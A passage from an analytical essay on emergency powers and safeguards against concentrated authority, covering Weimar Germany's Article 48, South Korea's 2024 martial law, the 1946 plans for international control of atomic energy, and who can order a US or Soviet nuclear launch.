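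Those governments began in March 1930, when the last coalition with a majority in the Reichstag broke up over unemployment insurance. President Paul von Hindenburg appointed Heinrich Brüning as chancellor, although Brüning had no majority. In July the Reichstag rejected Brüning's budget plan, so Hindenburg enacted it by decree. When the Reichstag voted to revoke the decree, Hindenburg dissolved the Reichstag and issued a new version. In the September election, the Nazis went from 12 seats to 107.

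After that, the Reichstag still had the constitutional right to revoke decrees, but the Social Democrats, the party best placed to use it, usually declined to vote against Brüning's decrees because they feared that another election would help the Nazis still more. The Reichstag passed 98 laws in 1930, 34 in 1931 and only 5 in 1932, while the number of emergency decrees rose from 5 to 44 and then 66.

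In July 1932 Chancellor Franz von Papen used Article 48 to remove the elected government of Prussia, which covered about three fifths of the country. This gave him control of the Prussian police, the largest force in Germany outside the army.

### The Reichstag Fire Decree and the Enabling Act

Hindenburg appointed Hitler chancellor on 30 January 1933 under the president's ordinary power to choose a chancellor, not under Article 48. On the night of 27 February, a fire destroyed the Reichstag's chamber, and the government blamed the communists. The next day Hindenburg used Article 48 again to issue the Reichstag Fire Decree, which suspended the seven basic rights "until further notice" and let the national government take over the powers of the states. The police arrested thousands of communists and other opponents.

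The Enabling Act of 23 March had a different legal basis from the Fire Decree, which had taken away people's protection from arrest. It was a constitutional amendment passed by the Reichstag, and it took away parliament's control over legislation by letting the cabinet make laws by itself, including laws that departed from the constitution.

The decree helped the act to pass. None of the 81 communist deputies elected that month could take their seats, 26 Social Democrats were also absent, and Nazi stormtroopers stood inside the hall. The vote was 444 to 94, with only Social Democrats against. Yet 444 was just over two thirds of all 647 seats, so the act could have passed even if every absent deputy had voted no. The government also needed the votes of conservatives and of the Catholic Centre Party, to which Hitler had made promises about the rights of the Church. Some of these deputies voted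 for the act out of fear, and others because they thought they were making a bargain.

The Enabling Act was due to expire on 1 April 1937. By then no other parties remained, and a Reichstag chosen by the Nazis renewed the act in 1937 and 1939. Hitler extended it himself in 1943. Legislatures have since put expiry dates in other laws that grant dangerous powers, including surveillance laws, but these dates protect people only while the body that votes on renewal is independent.

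Article 48 was one cause of the dictatorship among several. Germany had about six million registered unemployed in early 1933. From July 1932 the Nazis and communists together held more than half the seats in the Reichstag, so no democratic coalition could have a majority. Hindenburg's advisers believed they could control Hitler, and the army did not oppose him. Article 48 let Hindenburg govern without the parties from 1930, before the deadlock between them was complete, and so reduced the pressure on them to compromise. This counts against the defence that the parties were deadlocked anyway and somebody had to govern.

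### South Korea's martial law of December 2024

President Yoon Suk Yeol announced martial law on television at about 10:30 p.m. on 3 December 2024. He accused the opposition, which controlled the National Assembly, of plotting rebellion. According to the Law Library of Congress guide *FALQs* (Umeda, 2024), the president may proclaim martial law in a war or a similar emergency, but he must first discuss it with the cabinet. He must then notify the Assembly without delay and lift martial law if a majority of all its members ask him to.

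But according to the Asia Business Daily's *Full Text of Constitutional Court Ruling*, Yoon briefly told the prime minister and nine ministers of his plan and gave them no real chance to discuss it. A military proclamation then banned the activities of the Assembly and political parties. Police blocked the Assembly's entrances, and soldiers landed by helicopter and broke in through windows. Because too few members had yet arrived for a valid vote, Yoon ordered commanders to break down the door and drag out those inside.

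Some members climbed over fences to get in. Of the 300, 190 reached the chamber, and all of them voted to end martial law. Umeda writes that Yoon formally lifted it at 2:30 a.m., but Won (2025), in *South Korean Constitutional Court Upholds Impeachment of President Yoon*, writes that it lasted six hours, which would put the lifting at about 4:30.

The Assembly's first attempt to impeach Yoon failed on 7 December because too few members took part. A second succeeded a week later and suspended him from office. On 4 April 2025 the Constitutional Court removed him by eight votes to none. It accepted that he might sincerely have believed the opposition was paralysing the government. But it found that no national emergency had existed, and that he could have dealt with the Assembly by ordinary means, such as sending bills back for reconsideration.

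The criminal cases were still under way in early December 2026. In February 2026, a district court had sentenced Yoon to life in prison for leading an insurrection. *Two years after martial law* (Hwang, 2026) reports that prosecutors sought the death penalty on appeal and that the verdict is due on 26 January 2027. Yoon maintains that he used his presidential authority legitimately. He also received a separate seven-year sentence for violating ministers' right to deliberate, falsifying the official proclamation and using presidential guards to resist arrest. That sentence became final in July 2026 (Los Angeles Times, *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*, 2026).

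Prosecutions of other officials have had mixed results. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Two years after martial law, 75 have been indicted*, 56 of the 75 defendants face insurrection charges. In first trials, courts sentenced five senior military commanders to between nine and eighteen years in prison and acquitted fifteen people accused of insurrection. On 19 November 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the declaration was unconstitutional and unlawful, but it also made insurrection harder to prove by requiring that a defendant intended to undermine the constitutional order or was at least willing to accept that result. The court sent the case of the former prime minister, Han Duck-soo, back for a new ruling.

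### What stopped Yoon

The decisive legal feature was the Assembly's power to demand an end to martial law. A simple majority of its members could use this power without the agreement of the cabinet or a court. Hindenburg could lawfully dissolve a hostile parliament, but South Korea's 1987 constitution gives the president no such power, so Yoon had to send soldiers.

Even so, the margin was fairly small. The motion needed 151 votes, so it would have failed if the police and soldiers had kept out another 40 of the 190 members. The Constitutional Court attributed the quick vote partly to citizens' resistance and to the passive way soldiers and police carried out their orders, neither of which was part of the constitutional design.

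South Korea's history also suggests that the rule was not enough by itself. The constitution had given the Assembly the power to demand an end to martial law since 1962. In 1972, President Park Chung-hee declared martial law and unconstitutionally dissolved the Assembly. The army obeyed him, and the deputies could not meet to use their power. Won argues that the 2024 vote would have been impossible under authoritarian rule and credits the long development of democratic safeguards.

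The last step, lifting martial law, depended on Yoon. In 1955 the Supreme Court held that martial law stays in force until the president lifts it, even after the Assembly has demanded its end. The Asia Business Daily's *Supreme Court* points out that lawyers may disagree about whether the ruling still applies, because the duty to comply was then in an ordinary law and is now in the constitution. If Yoon had refused, each commander might have had to decide which side was right about the law.

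The requirement to consult the cabinet did not restrain Yoon. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Top court partially reverses ruling in former prime minister's martial law case* reports that the Supreme Court majority considered the meeting little more than a formality. Yoon went on television as soon as enough ministers had gathered. The law required him to hear their opinions but not to get their consent. A threshold authorisation rule would have required consent, although ministers the president has chosen may be unwilling to refuse him.

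Another weakness is that the person who declares an emergency may be able to create one. An appeals court ruled on 4 December 2026 that Yoon had approved drone flights into North Korea to provoke a reaction and so create the conditions for martial law. The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026) reports that the court sentenced him to 23 years, seven fewer than the lower court had. His lawyers had said the flights were a response to North Korean balloons carrying rubbish. If the court is right, Yoon was willing to increase the risk of an attack on his country to gain powers meant to defend it. Requiring a real emergency for martial law would not have prevented this, because a North Korean attack might have met that requirement.

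South Korea has since barred soldiers and police from entering the Assembly without its Speaker's approval, under a law of July 2025 described in International IDEA's *Government revises martial law rules to limit executive overreach* (2025). A larger reform, a constitutional amendment, failed in May 2026. It would have ended martial law immediately if the Assembly rejected it or did not approve it within 48 hours, according to The Straits Times' *South Korea Parliament drops constitutional amendment vote tied to martial law*. The Speaker gave up on the bill after the main conservative party boycotted one vote and then used a filibuster.

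Under that amendment, a president who kept members out of parliament would have blocked the vote he needed to continue martial law, whereas at present he blocks the vote that would end it. The amendment would also have settled the question raised by the 1955 ruling, because martial law would have lapsed without any action by the president. The disadvantage is that a real attack might stop the Assembly from meeting for two days, and the government would then lose emergency powers it needed to respond.

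### Whether emergencies cause democratic decline

Three cases are too few to show how often emergency powers damage democracies. In *Autocratization by Decree*, Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney (2021) used data on sixty democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that democratic decline was 75 per cent more likely under a state of emergency.

This is a relative figure. Suppose, as an invented example, that 4 in every 100 democracies begin to decline in an ordinary year. Under a state of emergency, 7 in every 100 would. Most emergencies could therefore end without lasting harm, even if states of emergency caused the entire increase.

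Emergency declarations probably do not cause all of the increase. Wars, terrorist attacks and economic crises lead governments to declare emergencies, but they can also weaken democracy directly. If a crisis alone raised the number in the example from 4 to 6, the declaration would account only for the rise from 6 to 7, an increase of about 17 per cent. Leaders who already want more power also have a reason to declare emergencies. In those cases the declaration is a method of attacking democracy, and without it they might have tried another. According to the appeals court's account of the drone flights, Yoon was one of these leaders, because he wanted martial law before any emergency justified it.

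The way democracy is measured may also add to the association. Ratings of democracy usually count free speech and freedom of assembly, which emergency decrees often restrict, so a country's rating can fall because of the emergency itself, even if the government later restores every right. A better test would compare governments that declared an emergency with governments that faced similarly severe crises and did not, and check whether their ratings recovered afterwards.

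Weimar Germany's democracy was in trouble before Hindenburg began to govern by decree, so its decline had other causes. But the Fire Decree allowed mass arrests within hours, and the Nazis probably could not have moved so quickly if they had first needed a new law. Emergency powers can make an attack on democracy faster and more likely to succeed even when they don't cause it.

*The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions* (2018), by the economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt, reports that about nine in ten constitutions contain emergency provisions. It introduces an index that measures how easily a government can declare an emergency and how much additional power it gains by doing so. Researchers can use the index to compare constitutions as well as declarations, and so examine whether stronger emergency powers protect people.

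Their later article, *Emergencies: On the Misuse of Government Powers* (2022), tested this with natural disasters, which suit such a test because governments can't cause an earthquake the way they can invent a plot. If Rossiter's argument applied to disasters, countries whose constitutions gave the executive more emergency power should have lost fewer lives in disasters of the same severity. Bjørnskov and Voigt instead found that more people died where the constitution gave the executive greater advantages, and that the harm was larger where an emergency was easier to declare. They had not expected this result, and they thought the most plausible explanation was that governments use disasters as a pretext for gaining power.

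The finding weakens the assumption that more power means better protection, but it doesn't refute Rossiter. Countries with poor public services or a history of authoritarian rule may be more likely to have strong emergency constitutions, and more of their people might have died under any rules. Disaster relief also depends heavily on local knowledge and working hospitals, whereas Rossiter was mainly concerned with wars, rebellions and economic collapse. In a rebellion, how quickly one person can command the army may matter much more.

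## The 1946 plan for international ownership of atomic energy

In June 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed that an international authority control the world's uranium and run every plant able to make material for a bomb. The authority would have been a centralised defence against nuclear war. Its designers expected that a country might one day seize the authority's plants, and they tried to limit what that country would gain.

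The proposal came from a committee that the US Secretary of State set up in January 1946 under his deputy, Dean Acheson. The committee asked five consultants to study the problem. David Lilienthal, the head of a public electricity agency, chaired the group, which included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) published their findings that March in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, usually known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

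In November 1945, the United States, Britain and Canada agreed that atomic bombs were destructive on a scale nobody had seen before, that no adequate military defence against them existed, and that no country could keep a monopoly of them. The 1946 plan started from these points.

### The case against relying on inspection

The consultants began with the idea of banning the bomb, letting each country develop atomic energy for peaceful purposes and sending inspectors to check, but they unanimously rejected it. Peaceful and military programmes use many of the same materials and plants, so an inspector who found a country producing plutonium would still have to work out how the country intended to use it.

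Inspection also faced serious practical difficulties. Barnard and colleagues cited an estimate that a single plant for separating uranium by diffusion would need 300 inspectors, who would have to check people of every rank as well as instruments and accounts. Inspectors would also have to keep track of scientists, and probably students. Barnard and colleagues doubted that able people would want a job that consisted mainly of looking for bad faith. Less able inspectors would fall behind the science and could not search intelligently for a factory "of whose principle of design and operation one has never heard".

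Inspection might even encourage cheating. If every country had plants it could quickly convert to making bombs, each would suspect the others and so have a reason to start a secret programme.

International ownership would make violations much easier to recognise. If only the authority could lawfully mine uranium, any other mine would be a violation, whatever its owner planned to do with the ore. This approach relied on uranium being the only natural material that could sustain a chain reaction, and on high concentrations of it seeming to occur only in special geological conditions. The authority would also do its own research, so that its staff would recognise new ways of making a bomb. The consultants accepted that a country might hide a single mine or plant, but thought it could not hide a programme large enough to be a threat.

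### What the authority would own and what nations would keep

The consultants called an activity dangerous if it helped to solve one of the three main problems of making a bomb: obtaining the raw materials, producing plutonium or uranium-235, and turning them into a weapon. The authority alone would

- search for, mine and refine uranium and, to a lesser extent, thorium
- enrich uranium, which means increasing its share of uranium-235
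- run the reactors that make plutonium and the plants that extract it
- carry out research on atomic explosives.

Nations and their citizens could, under light supervision,

- use radioactive tracers in medicine, science and industry
- run small research reactors
- run power stations on "denatured" fuel, which a bomb-maker would first have to purify.

The consultants wanted to centralise no more than security required, because too much centralisation "might make the price of security seem too high". In effect, they were trying to reduce attack risk while adding as little defence risk as possible. They still expected the authority to produce about half of all atomic power, because the plants that made fuel for the safer power stations would generate roughly as much power as those stations.

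The division relied heavily on denatured fuel. The consultants estimated that a country would need two or three years to turn the fuel from one large power station into a few weapons, but they admitted that new techniques might make denatured material usable in bombs. The authority would therefore have to keep reviewing which activities were dangerous. The consultants did not settle which changes it could make alone and which would need the approval of the United Nations or of individual governments. This gap mattered because a body that decides which activities are dangerous can enlarge its own monopoly.

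### Spreading the plants as protection against seizure

Barnard and colleagues did not think the authority could defend a plant against the country it stood in, and said a UN military guard would be "little more than a token". They proposed that the charter should require the authority to spread plants and stockpiles among countries, so that if one country seized those on its territory, others would have similar ones on theirs. The authority would also keep stockpiles small and design its plants to be as hard to misuse as possible. It would put strategic balance before economic need when deciding which countries received the dangerous plants.

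According to *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, a country that seized the plants on its soil would need a year or more to make enough weapons to have an important influence on a war. The seizure would be an unmistakable warning, and other countries could use the time to respond, if necessary by taking over the plants on their own soil and preparing for atomic war.

This design accepts that the authority could fail. Suppose, with invented numbers, that any country hosting the authority's plants has a 0.5 per cent chance each year of seizing them. If ten countries each host a tenth of the plants and act independently, the chance that at least one seizes its share is about 5 per cent a year, about ten times the risk with a single host. But that country would gain only a tenth of the authority's capacity. Spreading the plants therefore makes seizure more likely but less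 decisive. This is a good trade-off if the worst outcome is one country with a monopoly of atomic weapons, which it might use to dominate the rest permanently, but not if a small seizure is likely to set off a nuclear war.

The first seizure would also give every other host country a reason to seize the plants on its territory before its rivals were ready. The authority might then collapse and the arms race it was meant to prevent would begin, with more countries close to having a bomb than if the authority had never existed.

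Spreading the plants would also not prevent a group of countries from gaining control of the authority's governing body. Such a group could influence where new plants went, who received licences and whom the authority accused of cheating, without seizing anything. The consultants suggested that a UN body, perhaps the Security Council, should oversee the authority much as congressional committees oversee American agencies. They left the details to later negotiations.

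### Baruch's changes

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission. Baruch's speech of 14 June, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), kept the international authority, its monopoly on dangerous activities and the distribution of plants around the world. But it changed how countries would deal with violations and set a condition for American disarmament.

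The consultants had wanted violations to be obvious early enough for other countries to act, alone or together. A history from Los Alamos National Laboratory describes their approach as relying on openness and cooperation instead of immediate punishment. Baruch wanted the treaty to fix severe penalties in advance for offences such as illegally possessing a bomb, seizing a plant or interfering with the authority's work. Under the UN Charter, any of the five permanent members of the Security Council could veto a punishment. Baruch insisted that no country that broke the agreement should be able to protect itself with its veto.

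He justified this by the need for speed, telling the commission that "the bomb does not wait upon debate." He thought a country might need several years to build a bomb from scratch, but only 12 months if it seized one of the authority's plants, and perhaps much less if it had prepared in secret.

Removing the veto would stop a guilty country from blocking its own punishment, but it would also take away a protection that innocent countries have against a hostile majority. This increases the danger that a majority will capture the authority. The benefit was also uncertain, because forcing a great power to give up a seized plant could mean war, and a vote would not make that war easier to win.

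Baruch also said that the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after countries had agreed on a system of control, including punishments, and it was working effectively. Barnard and colleagues had said that the country must stop making bombs at some stage but had left the date open. The two positions were closer than they may seem, because Barnard and colleagues had also assured Americans that their country would be in a favourable position if the arrangement collapsed during the transition, since it would still have atomic plants on its territory.

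### Gromyko's counterproposal and the votes

Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet representative, Andrei Gromyko, reversed the order by proposing a ban first in *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (Gromyko, 1946). According to a press report from the time, *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, countries would destroy their existing bombs within three months and pass laws against violations within six.

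| | Acheson-Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs dangerous activities | An international authority | An international authority | No international owner |
| When the United States gives up its bombs | At a stage to be decided | Once controls and penalties are working | Within three months |
| How violations come to light | Any unauthorised mine or plant is a violation | Any unauthorised mine or plant is a violation | Mainly through cooperation among nations |
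| Who responds to violations | Other nations, alone or together | The United Nations, with no veto | National courts and the Security Council, with the veto |

On 24 July Gromyko rejected the American plan. Nuremberg Media's *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations* (2021) gives a one-sided account of the dispute but makes the main Soviet concern clear. The authority would decide by majority vote, outside the Security Council's control, and the United States could count on the majority. The Soviet Union feared that the United States might in practice control an international authority with the right to own mines and run plants on Soviet territory.

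Gromyko's own proposal had the same weakness the consultants had found in a simple ban. The United States would have destroyed its bombs within months, with no reliable way to tell whether another country was secretly building its own. According to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*, he replied on 31 July that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection and that the Security Council could impose sanctions on violators. But the Soviet Union, like the United States, could have vetoed sanctions against itself.

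The commission's majority sided with Baruch. Gromyko's telegram of 19 December (Wilson Center, 1946) passed on draft findings that a ban could work only as part of a treaty creating a full system of control. On 30 December the commission adopted its report, which recommended that no nation be able to veto punishments. Kihss (1946), in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, reported that the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The vote was a diplomatic success for Baruch, but it also supported the Soviet fear, because the Soviet Union had only one ally on the twelve-member commission.

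The report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union still had its veto. In the *Security Council Official Records* (1947), Gromyko called the American proposals one-sided and intended to secure a monopoly for one country. He said they postponed a ban indefinitely and that important parts conflicted with the UN Charter. The two sides never agreed. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, and the commission was dissolved in 1952, according to the forum post *you need to know about the baruch plan*. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, had much weaker powers.

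### Three explanations for the failure

*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) is the most detailed search of this episode for lessons about governing powerful technologies such as AI. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes. The two powers had conflicting interests around the world and very different expectations of the talks, and distrust between them had been growing since early 1945. They also find that by mid-1946 the American administration had given up whatever hope it had in international control. If so, the United States was presenting a plan that its own leaders did not expect to succeed.

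Of the possible explanations, Gromyko's speeches most directly support fear of capture. The Soviet Union had good reason to expect to lose votes. But diplomats may give the reasons that sound best, and restoring the veto would not have resolved his objections to the American monopoly and the delayed ban. The University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents, indicates that Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the talks carefully but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable.

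The Soviet Union had an alternative in its own bomb programme. The programme was under way before the talks began, and Zaidi and Dafoe write that the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki accelerated it. A Soviet bomb would provide protection that no majority could vote to remove. Fear of capture was therefore one reason to want a bomb, so the fear and the bomb programme overlap as explanations for the Soviet rejection of the plan. But a government determined to have a bomb in any case could have raised exactly the same objections to the authority.

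The United States was unwilling to give up its lead first, and a different voting rule would not have solved the problem this created. Each side wanted proof of the other's good faith before giving up its own protection. The authority's first major task was to take control of raw materials, which meant letting foreign geologists survey the Soviet Union while the United States still had its bombs. If the arrangement then broke down, the Soviet Union would have revealed useful information to a stronger rival. Under Gromyko's timetable, the United States would have taken the greater risk, because it would have given up its bombs without being sure that other countries were not building their own.

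The American lead was also worth less than it appeared. The consultants reported general agreement that the situation would change profoundly within five to twenty years, but the first Soviet test came less than three and a half years after their report. If leaders had known this, they might have been more willing to trade the monopoly away while it still had value, or they might have been more afraid of helping a rival that was already close behind.

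On this evidence, the dispute over who should disarm first was probably a greater obstacle than the veto. Baruch could have dropped his demand on the veto and kept the rest of his plan, but neither side could disarm first without exposing itself to a rival it distrusted.

### The limits of an untested plan

Nobody built the authority, so it is unknown whether its staff would have put the organisation before their own countries, or whether spreading the plants would have discouraged a seizure. The warning time of about a year was also an untested estimate. The failure of the talks does not mean the design was unsound, because countries may reject a safe arrangement when they distrust the people proposing it.

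The negotiations do show that spreading the plants did not answer the Soviet complaint about an American majority.

Zaidi and Dafoe caution that this is a single case and that one large shock might have changed its outcome. They therefore give more weight to how leaders reasoned and responded to information than to the final result. Historians have done less work on the Soviet side, so the evidence is weakest on whether a fear of capture decided Stalin's answer.

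## Who can launch nuclear weapons

After the 1946 plan for international ownership of atomic energy failed, each country that built nuclear weapons had to decide for itself who could order their use. A nuclear force should always work when its rightful commander gives the order, and never at any other time. The political scientist Peter Feaver called this the "always/never" problem in a 1992 book on American nuclear command.

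The two aims conflict because many precautions against one kind of failure make the other more likely. A lock that needs a code stops a rogue officer from using a weapon, but it also stops a loyal one if the code doesn't reach him during a war. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, quotes Feaver's description of nuclear command as a history of near trial and error, in which one fix after another had unintended effects.

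Giving one leader sole authority makes unauthorised use by subordinates less likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 commanders can each order a launch, and that each has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of doing so wrongly. Their combined risk is about 1 per cent a year. If only the president can order a launch, and he has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of doing so wrongly, the risk falls to 0.1 per cent a year, even though he is ten times more likely to make a wrong order than any one commander.

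But concentrating launch authority in one person increases two other dangers. An enemy may be able to prevent retaliation by killing that person or cutting their communications, which strategists call decapitation. And if the president makes a disastrous decision, the system will carry it out. This would not count as a failure under the always/never standard, because the order came from the right person.

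### The president's sole authority

President Truman first took personal control of atomic bombs to limit their use. *A Sobering Duty* (Kos and Gibbons, 2025) reports that after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the American military planned to use another bomb on 19 August 1945. When Truman learned of this, he told commanders not to use one without his explicit approval. In 1948, during the Soviet blockade of Berlin, he refused to give the armed forces custody of the bombs, saying he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" to decide when to drop one. That September, the National Security Council adopted a policy that left the decision to the president.

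Soviet missiles later made speed another reason for sole authority. The Congressional Research Service estimates that missiles from Russia could reach the United States in about 30 minutes, and missiles from submarines near the coast in about half that time. After the armed forces detected the attack and set up a call, the president might have less than ten minutes to decide whether to retaliate before the missiles landed.

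On that call, the defence secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and other senior officers would describe the attack and explain the president's options. They can advise him, but he does not need their agreement or Congress's, and neither can overrule him. He would identify himself with a code he carries on a card and give his order to the Pentagon, which would send it to the launch crews. Land-based missiles could leave their silos two minutes after the crews received the order, and nobody can recall a missile in flight.

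A US president could order a nuclear strike even when no attack was on its way, because the law does not limit the president to retaliation and the United States has never promised not to use nuclear weapons first.

### What the two-person rule checks

The two-person rule prevents anyone in the armed forces from handling or launching a nuclear weapon alone. Missile crews work in pairs, and both officers must confirm that a launch order is genuine. The United States has also used permissive action links since the 1960s. These locks require a code, so people who have a weapon cannot use it without authorisation.

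The launch system for land-based missiles shows how engineers tried to satisfy both halves of the always/never problem. Knight-Boyle writes that five crews of two officers control each squadron of 50 missiles, and that a launch needs the "votes" of two crews, which is a form of threshold authorisation. One crew cannot launch the missiles by itself, but two crews could still launch them if an enemy destroyed the other three or if those three refused the order.

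None of these checks tests whether the order is wise. Officers in a bunker can confirm that it came through the proper channel, but they know almost nothing about why the president gave it. They have to assume that somebody above them has considered whether it is lawful.

That responsibility falls mainly on the senior officers who receive the order first. Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, told Knight-Boyle that if a president demanded a strike without warning, these officers would ask why and bring in other officials. He found it implausible that they would carry out an illegal order. The Congressional Research Service expects legal doubts to lead more often to consultation and a changed order than to outright refusal. No president has tested these expectations.

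The law is a weaker restraint during a war. Greg Weaver, a former nuclear planner for the Joint Chiefs, said there is little protection against a president who becomes erratic in wartime. He argued, for example, that a strike that killed 7 million Russian civilians but saved 170 million Americans could be lawful, because the harm would be proportionate to the aim. The president would have to show that the strike would save those lives, but the officers judging his claim might have incomplete information and only minutes to decide.

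### Hering, Schlesinger and Milley

In 1973, Major Harold Hering, an Air Force officer training to command a missile crew, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force held that a launch officer did not need to know this. It took him off the course and later discharged him. Newspapers covered his case at the time, but the best-known wording of his question comes from later interviews.

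Hering had found a real gap, because the armed forces screen the people who handle nuclear weapons for mental fitness but no one screens the president. Yet a launch officer is badly placed to provide that check, since he cannot see the president or the evidence of an attack. If many officers withheld their votes until they felt sure the president was sane, an enemy might doubt that the United States would retaliate.

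The following year, officials close to President Nixon had similar worries, as he was drinking heavily and behaving erratically while the Watergate scandal ended his presidency. Knight-Boyle writes that the defence secretary, James Schlesinger, told military officials to seek approval from him or the secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, if Nixon ordered a nuclear launch. Her source is Schlesinger's obituary in the *New York Times*, published forty years later. Newspapers reported in August 1974, soon after Nixon resigned, that Schlesinger had kept a close watch on military orders. But no written instruction about nuclear weapons has become public, so the details depend heavily on later accounts by Schlesinger and others.

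The actions of General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs in January 2021, are better documented. Two days after President Trump's supporters attacked the Capitol, House Speaker Nancy Pelosi called Milley and, according to a letter she sent her colleagues that day, asked about ways to stop an "unstable president" from ordering a nuclear strike. Milley also called his Chinese counterpart to say the United States was not planning to attack, and he met the officers who would handle a launch order.

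Accounts differ on what Milley told those officers. A book published that September by the journalists Bob Woodward and Robert Costa reported that he instructed them to involve him before acting on any order. Milley testified later that month that he had only gone over the existing procedures. In a memorandum to Congress, which the Congressional Research Service summarises, he placed himself in the "chain of communication" but not in the chain of command. He said he would take part in the call that authenticates an order and make sure the president was fully informed.

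If Milley reminded officers to include an adviser, he left the president's authority intact, but if he told them to wait for his agreement, he required a second person's consent, which no law provided for. Neither he nor Schlesinger could have relied on such an instruction, because officers had no duty to follow it against the president's order. An official who could quietly block a reckless strike could also block a justified one, and would hold some of the power that civilian control is supposed to keep from generals.

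### Delegation and the Soviet Perimeter system

One answer to decapitation is to let others launch if the leader cannot. In the 1950s the United States had poor communications with its forces and almost no early warning, so in 1956 President Eisenhower authorised air defence units to use nuclear weapons against attacking bombers. By 1959 he had approved instructions that let certain senior commanders respond to a major attack if they could not reach him in time.

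This made retaliation more certain but brought back the danger Truman had wanted to avoid. In 1961 McGeorge Bundy, President Kennedy's national security adviser, warned that a commander facing a large Russian military action could start a nuclear war "on his own initiative" if he could not reach the president. Until 1968, other standing orders called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack. President Johnson changed them after every adviser at a meeting that October recommended it.

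Better warning and communications then allowed the United States to take the authority back. The last formal delegation appears to have ended in 1992, though some submarine crews could still physically launch without a code from outside until 1997. The president now depends instead on a command network with several backups, including aircraft that can transmit his orders if the command posts on the ground are destroyed. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) cites an estimate that the network has 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space.

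The Soviet Union prepared for a decapitation strike with a system called Perimeter, which entered service in 1985 and which Western writers often call the "Dead Hand". Most of what outsiders know about it comes from former Soviet officers. In their accounts, the leadership could activate Perimeter during a crisis. If sensors then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and the military high command had gone silent, a few officers in a protected bunker could launch special rockets. As these rockets flew over the country, they would broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles.

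Eisenhower's instructions left a commander to judge whether an attack was serious enough and whether he had tried hard enough to reach the president. Under Perimeter, the decision stayed with the leadership until several signs suggested the leaders were dead. Perimeter may also have made a hasty launch less likely, because a Soviet leader who received a doubtful warning could activate it and wait, knowing that his death would not prevent retaliation. But the Soviet government kept Perimeter secret, so the system could do little to discourage an American attack.

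The most important uncertainty is how much Perimeter depends on people. Former officers have said that Soviet planners considered a fully automatic version and rejected it, but no outsider has been able to verify this. It is also unclear what the sensors must detect, who can activate the system and how Russia has changed it since the Soviet era. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter was still on duty. In July 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, the former president, alluded to the Dead Hand in a threat during a public quarrel with Trump, but revealed nothing about how the system works.

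If the officers do make the final decision, they are a safeguard against faulty sensors, but a handful of people would be deciding whether to launch nuclear weapons when they could hardly check anything. A fully automatic version would remove the chance that they notice a mistake or refuse to launch.

### Proposals for a second consent

Most American reformers would leave the president free to retaliate alone but require someone else's involvement in a first strike.

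| Proposal | Who else takes part | When the rule would not apply |
|---|---|---|
| Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act (Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu) | Congress must approve | Retaliation for a nuclear attack |
| Nuclear First-Strike Security Act (Representative Scott Peters) | The defence secretary certifies that the order is valid and legal | Retaliation |
| Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman, 2017 | The defence secretary certifies that the order is valid, and the attorney general that it is legal | Enemy attack |
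| Steven Andreasen and Anthony Lake, 2026 | Congress approves, or its leaders at least give advice | For example, a declared war or a truly imminent nuclear attack |

Andreasen and Lake, who both worked on national security in the Clinton White House, made their proposal in *No single person should have the power to launch nuclear weapons* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). They were responding to the American war with Iran, during which Trump wrote on 7 April that "a whole civilization will die tonight". *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'* (Slovic and McDermott, 2026) also argues that the president's psychology increased the nuclear risk. Such judgements are hard to prove from a distance, which is a reason to prefer a rule that binds every president.

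The objection about speed is convincing for retaliation, as the reformers largely accept, but weaker for a first strike. Kehler himself offered the reassurance that officers would have time to question an unexpected order and call in advisers. If the system can tolerate that delay, it should be able to tolerate a required consultation. The difficult cases lie in between. For example, if a president believed that an enemy was about to launch, officials might waste time arguing over which rule applied.

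Some allies rely on the United States to deter attacks by threatening to use nuclear weapons first, and Dumbacher writes in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* that they want such commitments to continue. An enemy might take the threat less seriously if Congress had to vote before a strike. Some loss of credibility may be worth accepting if it prevents an impulsive strike, but nobody has measured either effect.

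Markey and Lieu argue that a nuclear first strike is an act of war, and that under the Constitution only Congress may begin a war. Opponents reply that the president, as commander-in-chief, decides how to use the armed forces. Their reply is stronger once a war is under way, because Congress would then be restricting only the choice of weapons.

Choosing the second person is also difficult. The defence secretary is the usual candidate, but the president appoints and can dismiss him, so he may be as unlikely to refuse as Yoon's ministers were in South Korea. If both officials had to approve retaliation, an enemy could also prevent it by killing either one. A list of substitutes would reduce this danger, but a president might then go down the list until someone agreed.

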